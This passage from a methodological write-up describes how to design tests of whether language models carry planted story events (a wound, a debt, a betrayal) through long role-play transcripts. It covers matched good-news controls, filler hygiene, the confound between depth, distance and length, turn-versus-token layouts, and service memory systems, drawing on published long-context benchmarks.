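The ledger is the most useful part of this design for a distance test. A fact stays on the active list until a reply gives a clear reason to remove it. If a healer mends the merchant's hand during the voyage, the ledger records the healing, so the judge does not count a later clean shot as a lapse.

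### Characters that wear off

A debt can also lapse because the character who should collect it has changed. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Each dialogue began with a description of the character. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe.

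To measure change, the researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut. With t rounds and n cuts, cut number i comes after

kᵢ = ⌊i × t / (n − 1)⌋ rounds, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 102 rounds and ten cuts, this gives 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102. Every question starts from a saved copy, like the recall questions in a distance test, so one long dialogue can serve for any number of them.

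As the dialogues went on, the models' replies matched the characters' background and style less well and became more like those of the same model with no character assigned. On the test questions, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character from the plain model was 41% lower after the full dialogue than at the start. The models slipped out of character faster when the user made ordinary requests, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length. Larger models stayed in character better, but they also got worse as the dialogues went on.

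Missing text did not cause any of this, because even the longest dialogues fit into every model's context window. They were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long, depending on the model, and took up less than a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Flash's window.

The fading also made harsh characters milder. Before any dialogue, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, stayed in character as Lestat and answered a question about hurting someone. After 102 interview rounds, it refused. Across all the models, characters refused more harmful requests as the dialogues went on, and their refusal rate approached the plain model's.

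A model that drifts out of character can appear to have forgotten an earlier event. At turn 300, the moneylender may pour wine because the model has stopped playing him as a hard man, even though it can still recall the debt. A tester can check this by planting the debt five turns before the end of an equally long transcript. If the moneylender is just as generous there, the distance to the debt is not the reason. Luz de Araujo and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because the description was always at the start, so its distance grew with the dialogue.

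### Relationships that change

The companion who sold the merchant to bandits is a harder case than a wounded hand, because the model has to keep track of a relationship. *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called LIFESTATE-BENCH. It uses *Hamlet*, with codes in place of the characters' names, and a new script set in a late-night diner. After each episode, the model answers questions as one of the characters. When asked about Claudius after the first episode, the model playing Hamlet should call him his uncle and stepfather, and after the second it should add that Claudius murdered his father.

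Models scored lowest on questions about relationships in all 16 combinations of model, memory method and script. DeepSeek-R1, given the full text of *Hamlet* up to that point, scored 86.4 out of 100 on questions about the character's own identity, 63.3 on events and 58.7 on relationships. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the order of the three question types is more useful than the scores.

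In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B's answers got worse from episode to episode as the story went on. The questions concerned the current episode and the answers were often in the newest text, so greater distance from the facts probably wasn't the cause. But the earlier history had grown, and it included older versions of the same relationships. A model that has read several scenes of friendship between the merchant and his companion may therefore describe them as friends even if the betrayal is recent.

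All of these are direct questions. *ArcANE* instead tests behaviour by presenting the same scene to a character at several stages of a novel. In one example, a former bully contacts Harry Potter after ten years and asks for help. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle, and agree late in the series.

The benchmark has 4,854 such test items from 19 novels. Before each scene, the model received background such as recent chapter summaries, retrieved passages or an outline of how the character had changed so far. The outline worked best for all six models, beating the next best background by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. A much shorter version gave only the name of each change and the character's current stage, without the events that had led there. It came within 2.6 points of the full outline for two of the three models that received it.

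The outlines had an advantage, however, because the same automatic process produced the outlines and the reference answers. *ArcANE* also doesn't measure the effect of distance in a text, since no model received the whole novel.

In *ArcANE*, the right answer changes with the stage of the story, but a distance test needs a scene whose right answer stays the same wherever the event was planted. If the companion saves the merchant's life during the voyage, forgiveness may then be the right response, as it is for the older Harry.

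### Position, harm and recall

Most of these stories contain plenty of harm, but none of the six studies pairs it with equally vivid good news, and neither do the tests on assistants.

| Study | Was the event's position controlled? | Was the event harmful? | Was recall checked? | What a distance test can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ConStory-Bench | No, only measured afterwards | Sometimes | No | Quoting both the fact and the passage that conflicts with it |
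| Yun and colleagues | No, only measured | Sometimes | No | A trigger that makes the event relevant |
| Ma and colleagues, NCP-Bench | No | Sometimes | No, the prompt lists the facts | A ledger of what is still unresolved |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Partly: description always first, length varied | No event | Partly, through questions about the character's background | One long transcript with many cut points |
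| Fan and colleagues, LIFESTATE-BENCH | No | Sometimes | Yes, but not behaviour | Asking how a relationship stands now |
| *ArcANE* | Only the stage of the story | Sometimes | No | Reusing one scene at several points |

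## How should the planted event and the scene that tests it be written?

A harm and its matched event should both have something to do in the test scene, and they should differ as little as possible except that one is bad news and the other good. For the merchant, three pairs might look like this:

| Harm | Matched event | Test scene |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant borrowed 200 silver from the moneylender, repayable on demand. | The moneylender borrowed 200 silver from the merchant, repayable on demand. | The moneylender opens his ledger at the merchant's page. The merchant sits down across from him. |
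| A thief drove a narrow knife through the merchant's right hand, and his fingers grew stiff and weak. | A healer slid a narrow ring onto the merchant's right hand, and his fingers grew quick and steady. | A guard runs for the alarm bell. The merchant aims at him and shoots. |
| The merchant's companion sold him to the bandits for a grey horse. | The merchant's companion bought him from the bandits for a grey horse. | The companion walks in. The merchant looks up and waits. |

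Each scene leaves the consequence to the model. The player decides whether the merchant forgives his companion, but the model decides how the companion behaves. Having sold his friend for a horse, the companion might come in ashamed, defiant or ready to run. If he slaps the merchant on the back as though they had parted on good terms, the betrayal no longer affects how the model plays him. The scene can't have him ask to be trusted "again", because that word reveals the betrayal.

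The debt pair has a less obvious problem. A moneylender has good reason to mention 200 silver he is owed and to avoid mentioning 200 silver he owes. Silence in the second case would be good characterisation, but it would make the model seem to remember debts better than credits. The open ledger is meant to prevent this, since the merchant's page should show the loan whichever way it went.

The shot has to be difficult, at a range where the merchant hits the guard about half the time when nothing has happened to his hand. The ring can then raise his hit rate, and the wound can lower it. If he already hits in 95 of 100 continuations, the wound can still easily lower the rate, but the ring can hardly raise it.

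Yun and colleagues collected setups and payoffs from book summaries. They accepted a setup only if it introduced something concrete that the story didn't resolve immediately, and the payoff had to add something new rather than just repeat the setup. Both rules suit planted events. The researchers also wanted setups that a reader would recognise as foreshadowing only in hindsight. This doesn't suit a debt, because it is clearly unresolved from the moment the merchant takes the money.

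### Matching a harm with a good turn

Length is the easiest property to match between versions. The two debt sentences contain the same eleven words, and the two betrayal sentences differ in only two. Studies of how people retell stories use similar materials. In an experiment with 1,080 people, *From Storytelling to Facebook* used stories of five or six sentences, each with a charged and a neutral version that differed in only one detail. For example, one story about a hospital epidemic blamed contaminated faeces in the version meant to disgust.

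Sentences of equal length can still differ in how well they are retained. People tend to pass on negative information more than positive, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, notes that language models show many of the same biases when they summarise the same material. A harm might therefore be more likely to persist, which would hide a tendency to soften it. But in *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 retellings and found that emotion became muted, especially morally charged negative emotion. It would be risky to assume that either bias is small or that they cancel out.

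Readers can help to check the match. Each reader should see only one version of a pair, within a page or so of the surrounding story, because anyone who sees both will guess what the test is about. The reader rates the event from 1 to 7 for vividness, specificity, surprise and importance, then reads the test scene and writes down what ought to happen. Suppose 50 people read each version and their vividness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The margin of error on the difference between the two averages is then

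1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.6 points.

If the averages differ by 0.1, the true difference could still be as large as 0.7. Finding no significant difference is therefore not enough to call two events matched. The tester should decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable and collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one.

Readers may also notice things the writer missed. For example, a moneylender who borrows money is odd, and readers may remember him for that reason. It might help to give the borrower the same excuse in both versions, such as a late ship.

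The number of mentions matters as much as the wording. After a stabbing, characters go on talking about blood and bandages for several turns, but after the gift of a ring, they say thank you once. If the transcript refers to the wound five times and the ring once, repetition could explain why the wound affects the story for longer. The tester should therefore write the aftermath too, with the same number of references in each version, counting indirect ones such as a wince.

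A perfect match is probably impossible, since a stabbing is vivid partly because it's bad. Even two sentences that differ by a single word may affect a model differently. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small open models sentences such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", with "rejected" in the negative version. Bad news had its largest effect in the early layers and good news in the middle or later ones. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" are distinctive enough to register without much context. It is unknown whether this holds for large models or makes any difference to a story.

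A practical answer is to write many pairs, including some in which readers found the good turn more vivid than the harm. If harms lapse more often in those pairs too, vividness is a poor explanation of the difference.

Venkatesh's materials also include a neutral sentence about receiving an email from the programme. A distance test can likewise use neutral text in the version without the planted event. Deleting the knife passage would shorten the transcript, so the tester can replace it with one in which a glover measures the merchant's right hand for a pair of gloves.

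The planted event also has to fit the story around it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, points out that a planted fact is easier to find when it is unrelated to the surrounding text. A knife attack during a calm discussion of salt prices would stand out for this reason. It would fit better in a story with rough characters, where a scuffle could break out at several points.

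### Three months or three hundred turns

In fiction, a month can pass in three words and a ten-minute conversation can fill twenty pages, so a wound inflicted 60,000 tokens earlier may be an hour old or long healed.

To separate story time from distance, the tester can begin the test scene with either "The next morning" or "Three months later" and leave everything else alone. Both phrases have three words, though their token counts may differ, and the tester should adjust the text if they do. Combining these openings with two distances, say 1,000 and 60,000 tokens, gives four versions of the scene:

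- If the cut stops mattering after three months at both distances but still matters the next morning, the model is probably allowing for healing.
- If it stops mattering the next morning, but only when 60,000 tokens lie in between, story time can't be the reason.

The debt is a useful comparison because, unlike an injury, it doesn't lessen with time. After three months the moneylender should want his silver at least as much as before, and he may want interest. If the debt also fades after three months at both distances, the model may be discounting problems because they are old. The ring should work equally well on either date unless the story says its magic wears off.

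The same filler has to make sense before both openings, so it can't show days or seasons passing. The merchant's voyage therefore has to be replaced, perhaps with a night-long salt auction at a harbour inn. Sixty thousand tokens are about 45,000 words, which take some five hours to read aloud, so even filler of that length could pass for one eventful night. The thief and the healer can both turn up at an inn. The companion's deal with the bandits is a little harder to fit in, but the same line can follow both versions of it: "By the next round of bidding, he was free and back at the table." An escape would fit only the betrayal, since in the other version the companion has already bought the merchant's freedom.

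### Events that the story has settled

To catch false alarms like those in *TriggerBench*, the distance test also needs resolved versions, in which the story settles the matter before the test scene:

- The merchant counts 200 silver into the moneylender's palm, and the moneylender burns the note.
- A healer's salve closes the wound, and an hour later the merchant is cracking walnuts in his right fist.
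- The companion gives himself up to the bandits in the merchant's place, and the merchant declares them even.

The resolution has to be complete, because a bandaged hand may still be useless and a partial payment leaves some of the debt. The walnuts show clearly that the hand has recovered. Betrayal is less clear-cut, because people remember what they have forgiven. The model has made no error if the companion is a little awkward when he walks in, but it has missed the resolution if he begs for mercy as though he had never made amends.

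Most of the matched events can also be resolved, as when the moneylender repays the loan or the merchant sells the ring. The rescue can't be resolved as neatly, because gratitude doesn't end when the merchant buys his companion a new horse.

The resolved version of a transcript mentions the debt again when it is settled, so its last reference to the debt is more recent than the unresolved version's. The unresolved version can include a passage of the same length in the same place, such as one in which the merchant counts 200 sacks into a warehouse and a clerk burns the old labels, but this doesn't remove the difference in recency. The resolved version can show whether the model stops bringing up the debt once it is settled, but it is not a fair comparison for measuring the effect of distance.

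### Two checks before the long runs

Before adding any filler, the tester should run every item in two shorter forms. In the *short check*, the model gets only the planted event and the test scene, and its response should show the event's effect. In the *blind check*, the model gets only the test scene, and it should rarely produce that effect by guessing. Both checks come from *TriggerBench* but need some changes for stories.

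The five runs that Zhang and colleagues used for their blind check are too few for a story. If a model produces an effect by chance with probability g, the probability that n runs don't reveal it is

(1 − g)ⁿ.

Suppose the merchant's hand slips in 20% of continuations even though nothing has happened to it. Five runs would show no slips 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and twenty runs would show none about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). The tester needs twenty runs because a shot can go wrong for many reasons.

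It is also useful to know what the model does by default, because a default can look like memory. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026), in *MWE-ECL*, built a test around this problem. At the end of a long text, a character called Riley "spilled the beans", and the model has to decide whether Riley revealed a secret or dropped some beans. The text begins either with a team guarding confidential plans or with a warehouse full of kidney beans and lentils. The last sentence is the same in both cases. The researchers also ran it without either beginning to find each model's default reading, then calculated an override rate:

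override rate = (default wrong, but answer right with the opening scene) / (default wrong).

DeepSeek V4 Pro could identify the opening scene in 98.9% of the cases where its default was wrong, but it changed its reading in only 80.6% of them. The other seven models changed their readings more often, in up to 100% of cases.

The merchant's bow scene works the same way, with a wound and a ring that push one shot in opposite directions. A model that lets every hero hit the target would appear to take the ring into account every time but never the wound. Comparing both versions with one that has no event shows whether the events changed the outcome. If the merchant hits 50% of the time with no event, 48% with the wound and 52% with the ring, neither event has had much effect. If the figures are 50%, 20% and 80%, both have.

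The short check needs a different rule for discarding items from the one in *TriggerBench*, which drops a scenario if GPT-4.1 still fails on it after repairs. That rule makes sense for measuring forgetting, but a distance test also has to detect softening, and the rule would remove the evidence of it. Suppose the ring improves the shot in 18 of 20 short runs, but the wound spoils it in only 4. Because the wound is so recent, that looks like softening. If a tester writes 40 harms and discards the 16 that the model lets lapse in the short check, only harms that the model carries through remain. The test will then show harms lasting as well as benefits at close range, even if the model tends to soften harms.

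What to do next depends on whether the wound and the ring each affect the shot. If neither does, the scene is probably at fault, and the tester should rewrite it. If only the ring has no effect, it may be too weak a charm. If only the wound has no effect, the pair stays in the test, provided readers agree that the wound should have mattered. He et al. similarly had people check the intended answers without seeing the models' replies, and in English all 100 of their judgments agreed with the researchers.

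A pair like this is of little use for measuring the effect of distance, because a wound that already lapses in 16 of 20 short runs leaves little room for more lapses in long ones. It should still count towards the comparison of harms with matched events.

A model used for the short check can gain an advantage if it is also one of the models tested. *TriggerBench* screened its scenarios with GPT-4.1 and then included GPT-4.1 in the test, so the remaining scenarios were ones it could handle. Having readers decide which items are fair avoids this problem.

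### Words that point back to the event

A test scene can give the answer away by repeating words from the planted event. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) changed the usual needle test so that the question and the hidden fact shared almost no words, and the model had to connect them by meaning. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Models scored much better on long texts when shared words were put back in.

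Later results show that the difficulty persists in models newer than GPT-4o. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test with such models in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. In one item, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. An easier question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and a harder one asks who can't eat brandade. Answering the harder question also requires knowing that brandade contains fish.

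At 200,000 characters, GPT-5 answered all 16 easier and all 16 harder questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got all the easier ones right but only 8 of the harder ones, down from 14 at 10,000 characters. Gemini 3 Flash got 13 of the harder questions right at 200,000 characters and 11 at 10,000, so it had trouble making the connection, not handling the length. With only 16 questions per score, small differences mean nothing, but Sonnet's drop is large.

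Small models struggle most. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa questions fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, while its score on an ordinary question-answering task fell from 86.4% to 77.0%. The two tasks differ in more than shared words, so the contrast can't be attributed to wording alone.

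In the merchant's case there is no question to help, so the words of the player's line are even more important as a cue. Here are two versions of the bow scene, each 18 words long:

- With overlap: "With the fingers of his right hand on the string, the merchant aims at the guard and shoots."
- Without overlap: "With the first arrow from his quiver on the string, the merchant aims at the guard and shoots."

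The sentences about the knife and the ring both contain "fingers", "right" and "hand", so the overlapping version helps both events equally. A scene that mentioned stiff fingers would help only the wound. Both versions leave it to the model to write whether the arrow hits.

Running both versions at the same distance shows how much the cue helps. If the wound affects the shot only when the player mentions the hand, the model probably needs the cue to retrieve the event. The scene without overlapping wording is closer to ordinary play, where players don't choose their words to remind the model of earlier events.

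Even with shared words removed, some links are harder than others. The model needs one step to get from weak fingers to a bad shot. If the transcript mentioned only the knife, the model would also have to infer that the fingers were weak, much as it had to work out what was in the brandade. The wound and ring sentences both describe the fingers, so they require the same number of steps.

Some overlap between a planted event and the scene that tests it is unavoidable. The moneylender has to appear in both the loan and the scene that tests the debt, but the thief with the knife has no reason to return for the bow shot that tests the wound. The moneylender's return is a cue that the wound's test lacks, so each harm should be compared with its own matched event, not with the other harms.

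### What the filler must leave out

Filler looks like the unimportant part of the transcript, but careless filler can remind the model of the event, cancel it or confuse it with another. The tester should look for several faults:

- **Fresh mentions.** If the merchant rubs a sore hand at midnight, the wound is no longer as far back as the tester thinks. "I owe you one" may be enough to call up the debt.
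- **Accidental resolution.** A festival at which lenders forgive all debts is easy to spot. It is harder to notice that the merchant shuffles cards or carries a crate without trouble, which quietly tells the model that his hand is fine.
- **Competing wounds or debts.** If he also burns his left hand and borrows from an innkeeper, a wrong detail in the test scene may come from confusion. For the same reason, each transcript should contain only one of the three planted events.
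- **Changes of tone.** A night that begins with a stabbing and turns into farce gives the model a good reason to drop the injury.

There is some evidence on how much rivals matter, but it comes from question answering. In *UNREAL* (2026), adding passages retrieved for their similarity to a NoLiMa question lowered scores more than adding the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as more were added. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested several kinds of rival records. When the rivals had the same format as the right record, a Claude model lost 11 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lost 3 points, which could be chance, and it still cited the right record even when it answered wrongly. No other comparison showed a clear effect, including the one with nearly identical names. One clear result among several comparisons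 is weak evidence, but it suggests that a second loan on the same terms is a bigger risk than an innkeeper whose name resembles the moneylender's.

Modarressi and colleagues cleaned their filler in two stages, and the same method would work for stories. They first removed passages with words close in meaning to the questions' key words, then had a model check the text piece by piece for anything that could count as an answer. For the merchant, the search would cover hands, fingers, injuries, loans and promises. A person should also read the whole filler once for each planted event with that event in mind, because the card-shuffling looks harmless to someone who isn't thinking about the wound.

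If a model writes the filler, its tone needs particular attention. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, texts that started with different levels of emotion drifted towards the same subdued manner. If a tester lengthens the story by having a model repeatedly extend or rewrite it, the long versions may be milder than the short ones. The effect of the milder tone would then look like an effect of length. Readers could detect the difference in tone by rating short extracts without knowing which version they come from.

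The filler can also change what the model would guess without the planted event. He and colleagues replaced some of their neutral filler with hints that favoured the wrong reading. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the hints shifted the default reading far more than they affected its ability to identify the opening scene. Other models reacted differently. The blind check on the bare test scene would miss this, so the tester should run it again with all the filler included and the glover in place of the thief.

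## How should depth, distance and length be varied?

A tester who moves the merchant's wound, or adds more story around it, always changes at least two measurements at once. Let p be the token at which the planted event starts, L the length of the transcript, and D the distance from the event to the test scene, which comes last. Ignoring the few tokens that the event itself takes up,

D = L − p.

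If a wound occurs at token 8,000 of an 80,000-token transcript, it is 72,000 tokens from the end. Moving it to token 40,000 reduces that distance to 40,000 tokens, unless the tester lengthens the transcript to 112,000 tokens.

### Why straight-line effects cannot be separated

Suppose the lapse rate rises by 4 percentage points for every 10,000 tokens of distance, and nothing else affects it. Alternatively, suppose distance has no effect, but the rate rises by 4 points for every 10,000 tokens of length and falls by 4 points for every 10,000 tokens later that the event starts. Because distance (D) is length (L) minus the event's starting position (p), 4L − 4p = 4D, so both explanations predict the same lapse rate for any possible transcript.

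The same is true of any straight-line effects. If the lapse rate is

a + b₁p + b₂L + b₃D,

then adding a number s to b₁ and b₃ and subtracting it from b₂ changes no prediction, because s(p + D − L) = 0. Running the test more often doesn't help.

Epidemiologists have the same problem because a person's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth. In a distance test, distance corresponds to age, length to the calendar year and the starting token to the year of birth. *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research* explains that a linear trend across birth years cannot be separated from one across calendar years, although their sum can be estimated.

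Curved effects are easier to separate because, as *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* points out, only the straight-line parts cancel out. Suppose the lapse rate jumps from 5% to 30% when the distance passes 10,000 tokens, in transcripts of 24,000, 48,000 and 96,000 tokens. The jump comes at starting tokens 14,000, 38,000 and 86,000, so it follows the distance and not the start or the length. A dip in carry-through halfway into every transcript would follow depth (p / L).

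A tester could also estimate the linear effects by assuming that one of the three measurements has no effect. Choosing the starting token for this is tempting but risky, because some models favour the opening of a text.

### Three layouts

There are three simple ways to vary the transcript, each of which holds one measurement still.

| Layout | Event starts at token | Distance | Transcript length |
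|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, event moves | 79,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| | 2,000 | 78,000 | 80,000 |
| Fixed distance, text added before the event | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| | 39,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| | 79,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Fixed start, text added after the event | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |
| | 2,000 | 78,000 | 80,000 |

The fixed-length layout uses the same filler in every version and changes only where the event is placed, so neither the filler's content nor its amount can explain a change in results. But an event far from the test scene is also near the start of the transcript, so this layout can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of appearing early.

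The fixed-distance layout shows the effect of extra text while the distance between the wound and the bow scene stays the same, so that distance can't explain any increase in lapses.

The fixed-start layout resembles ordinary play, where the story continues after the stabbing. It measures how much a longer story hurts performance in total, as distance and length grow together.

The nine rows describe only six different transcripts, because the layouts share their end points. Suppose the wound lapses in 10% of continuations in the 3,000-token transcript, in 15% when it starts at token 79,000 of 80,000, and in 45% when it starts at token 2,000 of 80,000. Continuing the story for another 77,000 tokens after the stabbing then raises the lapse rate by 35 percentage points. The longer transcript accounts for 5 of those points, since they appear even when the wound is recent, and the wound's earlier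 position accounts for the other 30.

With blank space in the fixed-distance layout, Du and colleagues measured drops of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. In the fixed-start layout, with 30,000 blank tokens between the information and the question, the largest drops were 48 points for Llama and 30 for Mistral. Length alone seems to explain a good part of the loss in these models, though the comparison is rough because the largest drops in the two layouts may come from different tasks.

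A reanalysis in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* shows how testing a single layout can mislead. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, answered 40 questions with Wikipedia passages. With 20 passages, accuracy was 52.5% when the answer came first and between 32.5% and 40% at the four other positions tested. When the answer always came first, accuracy was 55%, 52.5% and 55% with 10, 20 and 30 passages, so those tests alone would have given no sign that position mattered. The evidence is weak because a single question changes accuracy by 2.5 points.

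### A grid for one model

A full grid contains all three layouts. The grid below is for a model with a 128,000-token context window, and each cell gives the token at which the event starts.

| Distance | Length 24,000 | Length 48,000 | Length 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23,500 | 47,500 | 95,500 |
| 12,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 | 84,000 |
| 23,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 73,000 |
| 47,000 | – | 1,000 | 49,000 |
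| 95,000 | – | – | 1,000 |

Each column is a fixed-length layout, with the event near the start, the middle and the end. Each row with more than one entry is a fixed-distance layout. The three cells marked 1,000 form a fixed-start layout.

The lengths fill 19%, 38% and 75% of the window, on both sides of the halfway point where Veseli and colleagues saw the advantage of material at the beginning fade. They tested seven lengths, from 6% to 100% of the window. A tester who suspects a threshold should add lengths around it.

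Testing only short transcripts is also risky. In another *Context Poisoning* experiment, GPT-4.1 answered 65% to 68% of 100 questions correctly at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000. The decline is uncertain with so few questions, but a test that stopped at 32,000 tokens could not have detected it. For a model with a million-token window, the longest transcript should therefore be several hundred thousand tokens.

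At a distance of 500 tokens, the stabbing comes only a turn or two before the shot. This row tests whether the model can write the consequence at the end of a long story. The short check cannot test this because it has no filler.

The tester can make all the transcripts from one 96,000-token story. The night-long salt auction is convenient because each lot is a small episode that the tester can drop or move. Using different lots in different copies keeps one memorable bidding war from always appearing at the same point. The tester must keep everything the test scene needs, including the passage in which the merchant gets his bow.

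*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows that careless cutting can produce a large effect that has nothing to do with length. One of its tests hides simple facts about people and objects in the text of old books. When Arjmandi removed the middle of each prompt until a quarter was left, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%, but the facts had survived in fewer than 1% of the prompts. When Arjmandi removed only irrelevant text, the score was 93% before and 95% after. Two smaller Claude models gained 8 and 10 points from this careful cut, so the irrelevant text had been lowering their scores, and removing the middle had hidden this.

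### The reminder condition

In the reminder condition, the tester adds a plain sentence just before the player's last line. The sentences below are equally long, so the three versions differ only in content:

- **Wound:** "The merchant's right hand was still stiff and weak from the knife."
- **Ring:** "The merchant's right hand was still quick and steady from the ring."
- **No reminder:** "The merchant's left boot was still cold and damp from the harbour."

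For each length, the tester tries the reminder twice, once with the event at token 1,000 and once with it 500 tokens from the end. The near version is needed because a reminder may help for reasons other than recency, as with the repeated problems in the Context Rot Evaluation by Zhang and colleagues. If the reminder raises carry-through by 10 points when the event is recent and by 40 when it is old, about 30 points of the 40-point gain depend on the event's position.

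The sentence about the stiff hand might make the merchant miss even if the model retained nothing about the thief. The tester can check this by putting the same sentence into the transcript where a glover merely measured the hand. If the merchant misses just as often there, the reminder is causing the misses by itself rather than helping the model recall the thief.

The grid has 12 cells for the wound and 12 for the ring. The reminders add 12 versions, and the glover adds three, one per length, if his place in the story makes no difference. Generating one continuation for each of the 39 versions would take about 2.3 million input tokens. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, at about $10,000.

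### Ten long turns or a hundred short ones

Players count turns, but the size of a context window is measured in tokens, and the same number of tokens can span very different numbers of turns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, assembled conversations of about 100,000 tokens from several sources. Those made of ordinary chats averaged 519 turns, and those from an assistant that uses software tools averaged 120.

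Turn count alone is a poor measure of distance. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and models' scores. It describes turn count as a weak measure of history because turns can be any length. However, its conversations were short compared with the models' context windows, so the result doesn't rule out an effect over hundreds of turns. Each turn also adds a request and a change of speaker, which could affect performance even if the number of tokens stays the same.

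The tester can separate turns from tokens by varying the stretch between the stabbing and the bow scene:

| Turns in between | 100 tokens per turn | 1,000 tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| 100 | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |

Ten turns of 1,000 tokens and a hundred turns of 100 tokens both put the stab wound 10,000 tokens back, so a difference in results between them comes from how the text is divided. Most of the wording can stay the same if the narrator covers ten auction bids in one reply instead of pausing after each for the player. Comparing ten short turns with ten long ones changes the distance in tokens but not in turns. Extra text before the stabbing can keep the total length equal.

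A model that has just read ten long replies will probably write another long one, which has more room to mention a planted consequence such as a trembling hand. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, models that wrote longer replies also met more of the scoring criteria. The tester should therefore keep the last few turns before the test scene identical in every version and give the same instruction about reply length.

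### Fixed transcripts and live play

In the grid, the model reads a story written by someone else, so the tester controls exactly where the wound appears. But the grid misses cases where the model contradicts the wound in its own earlier turns. During live play, the model might have the merchant haul a crate ashore at turn 40 and climb a rope at turn 90. By turn 300, the model has written two scenes that give good reason to believe his hand is fine. A clean shot then fits the recent story, and the actual lapse happened 260 turns earlier.

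Borrowed text can also change how well a model writes. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) rewrote the character's replies in five real role-play conversations, making one version in better prose and one in worse, while keeping the player's lines and all plot events the same. Four models continued both versions, and their replies scored 4.64 out of 5 after the better prose and 4.30 after the worse. The gap was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the better prose.

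These scores measure general quality, and nobody checked whether old injuries lasted. The lesson for a distance test is that models should be compared on the same filler, and that a ranking from one transcript may not hold on another.

In live play, no two sessions contain the same events, the player may mention the wound at any time, and the bow scene is hard to reach at a set distance. A second model can play the merchant to save human effort, but a poor imitation of a player steers the story too. Zhu and colleagues showed a judge pairs of messages, one real and one simulated, and asked which was human. A model only told to act as the player fooled the judge 18% of the time. Models trained on each person's own chats did so 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if real and simulated messages were indistinguishable.

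Replaying saved sessions can connect the two methods:

1. The model under test narrates a live session in which the thief stabs the merchant at turn 12, and continues to the bow scene.
2. The same model narrates another session with the glover at turn 12 and no wound.
3. The tester copies the second session and replaces the glover with the thief. In further copies, the stabbing moves to later turns.
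4. The tester edits out any passage after the stabbing in which the merchant uses his right hand freely, and adjusts the lengths to match.
5. The model continues every copy from the bow scene.

The replayed copies give the tester the control of a fixed transcript while keeping the model's own style. The tester can also compare the copy with the stabbing at turn 12 to a live session at the same distance from the stabbing. If the model neglects the wound in 70% of continuations of the live session and 40% of continuations of the replayed one, its earlier neglect of the wound may account for the 30-point difference. The plots of the two sessions will also differ in other ways, so the tester needs many such pairs to show this.

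A more direct check is to rewrite the narrator's replies in the live session while keeping the player's lines and the plot the same, as Zhu and colleagues required for their rewrites. In one version, the merchant hauls the crate with his left hand. In the other, he hauls it and the narrator mentions neither hand.

### What a deployed service sends to the model

A role-play service needs a separate condition because it may never send the model the planted event. For example, the model on JanitorAI, a service for chatting with characters, could read about 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, and older text was dropped, according to the service's *Chat Memory & Context Management*, last updated in July 2025. In the grid above, such a model would receive the stabbing only in the cells with a distance of 500 tokens. In the other nine cells, the text sent to the model would leave it out.

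The page advises players to keep a short memory, with a section for important past events that still affect the story. Its example is a character who betrayed the player a year ago. So whether the merchant's companion remembers selling him may depend on whether the player wrote it down. A test of this service should include one version with an empty memory and one in which the player has followed the advice.

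Other systems write the memory themselves. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MOOM*, describe one for very long role-play. It packs the dialogue six turns at a time, summarises it, and merges the summaries in groups of five into shorter ones. A separate part keeps a profile of the player. To limit the size of the memory, the system scores each item after every round, meaning one utterance and its reply. Leaving out a tiny constant, the score is

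S = 0.1 / (eᵃ + 1) + 0.9 × (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + …),

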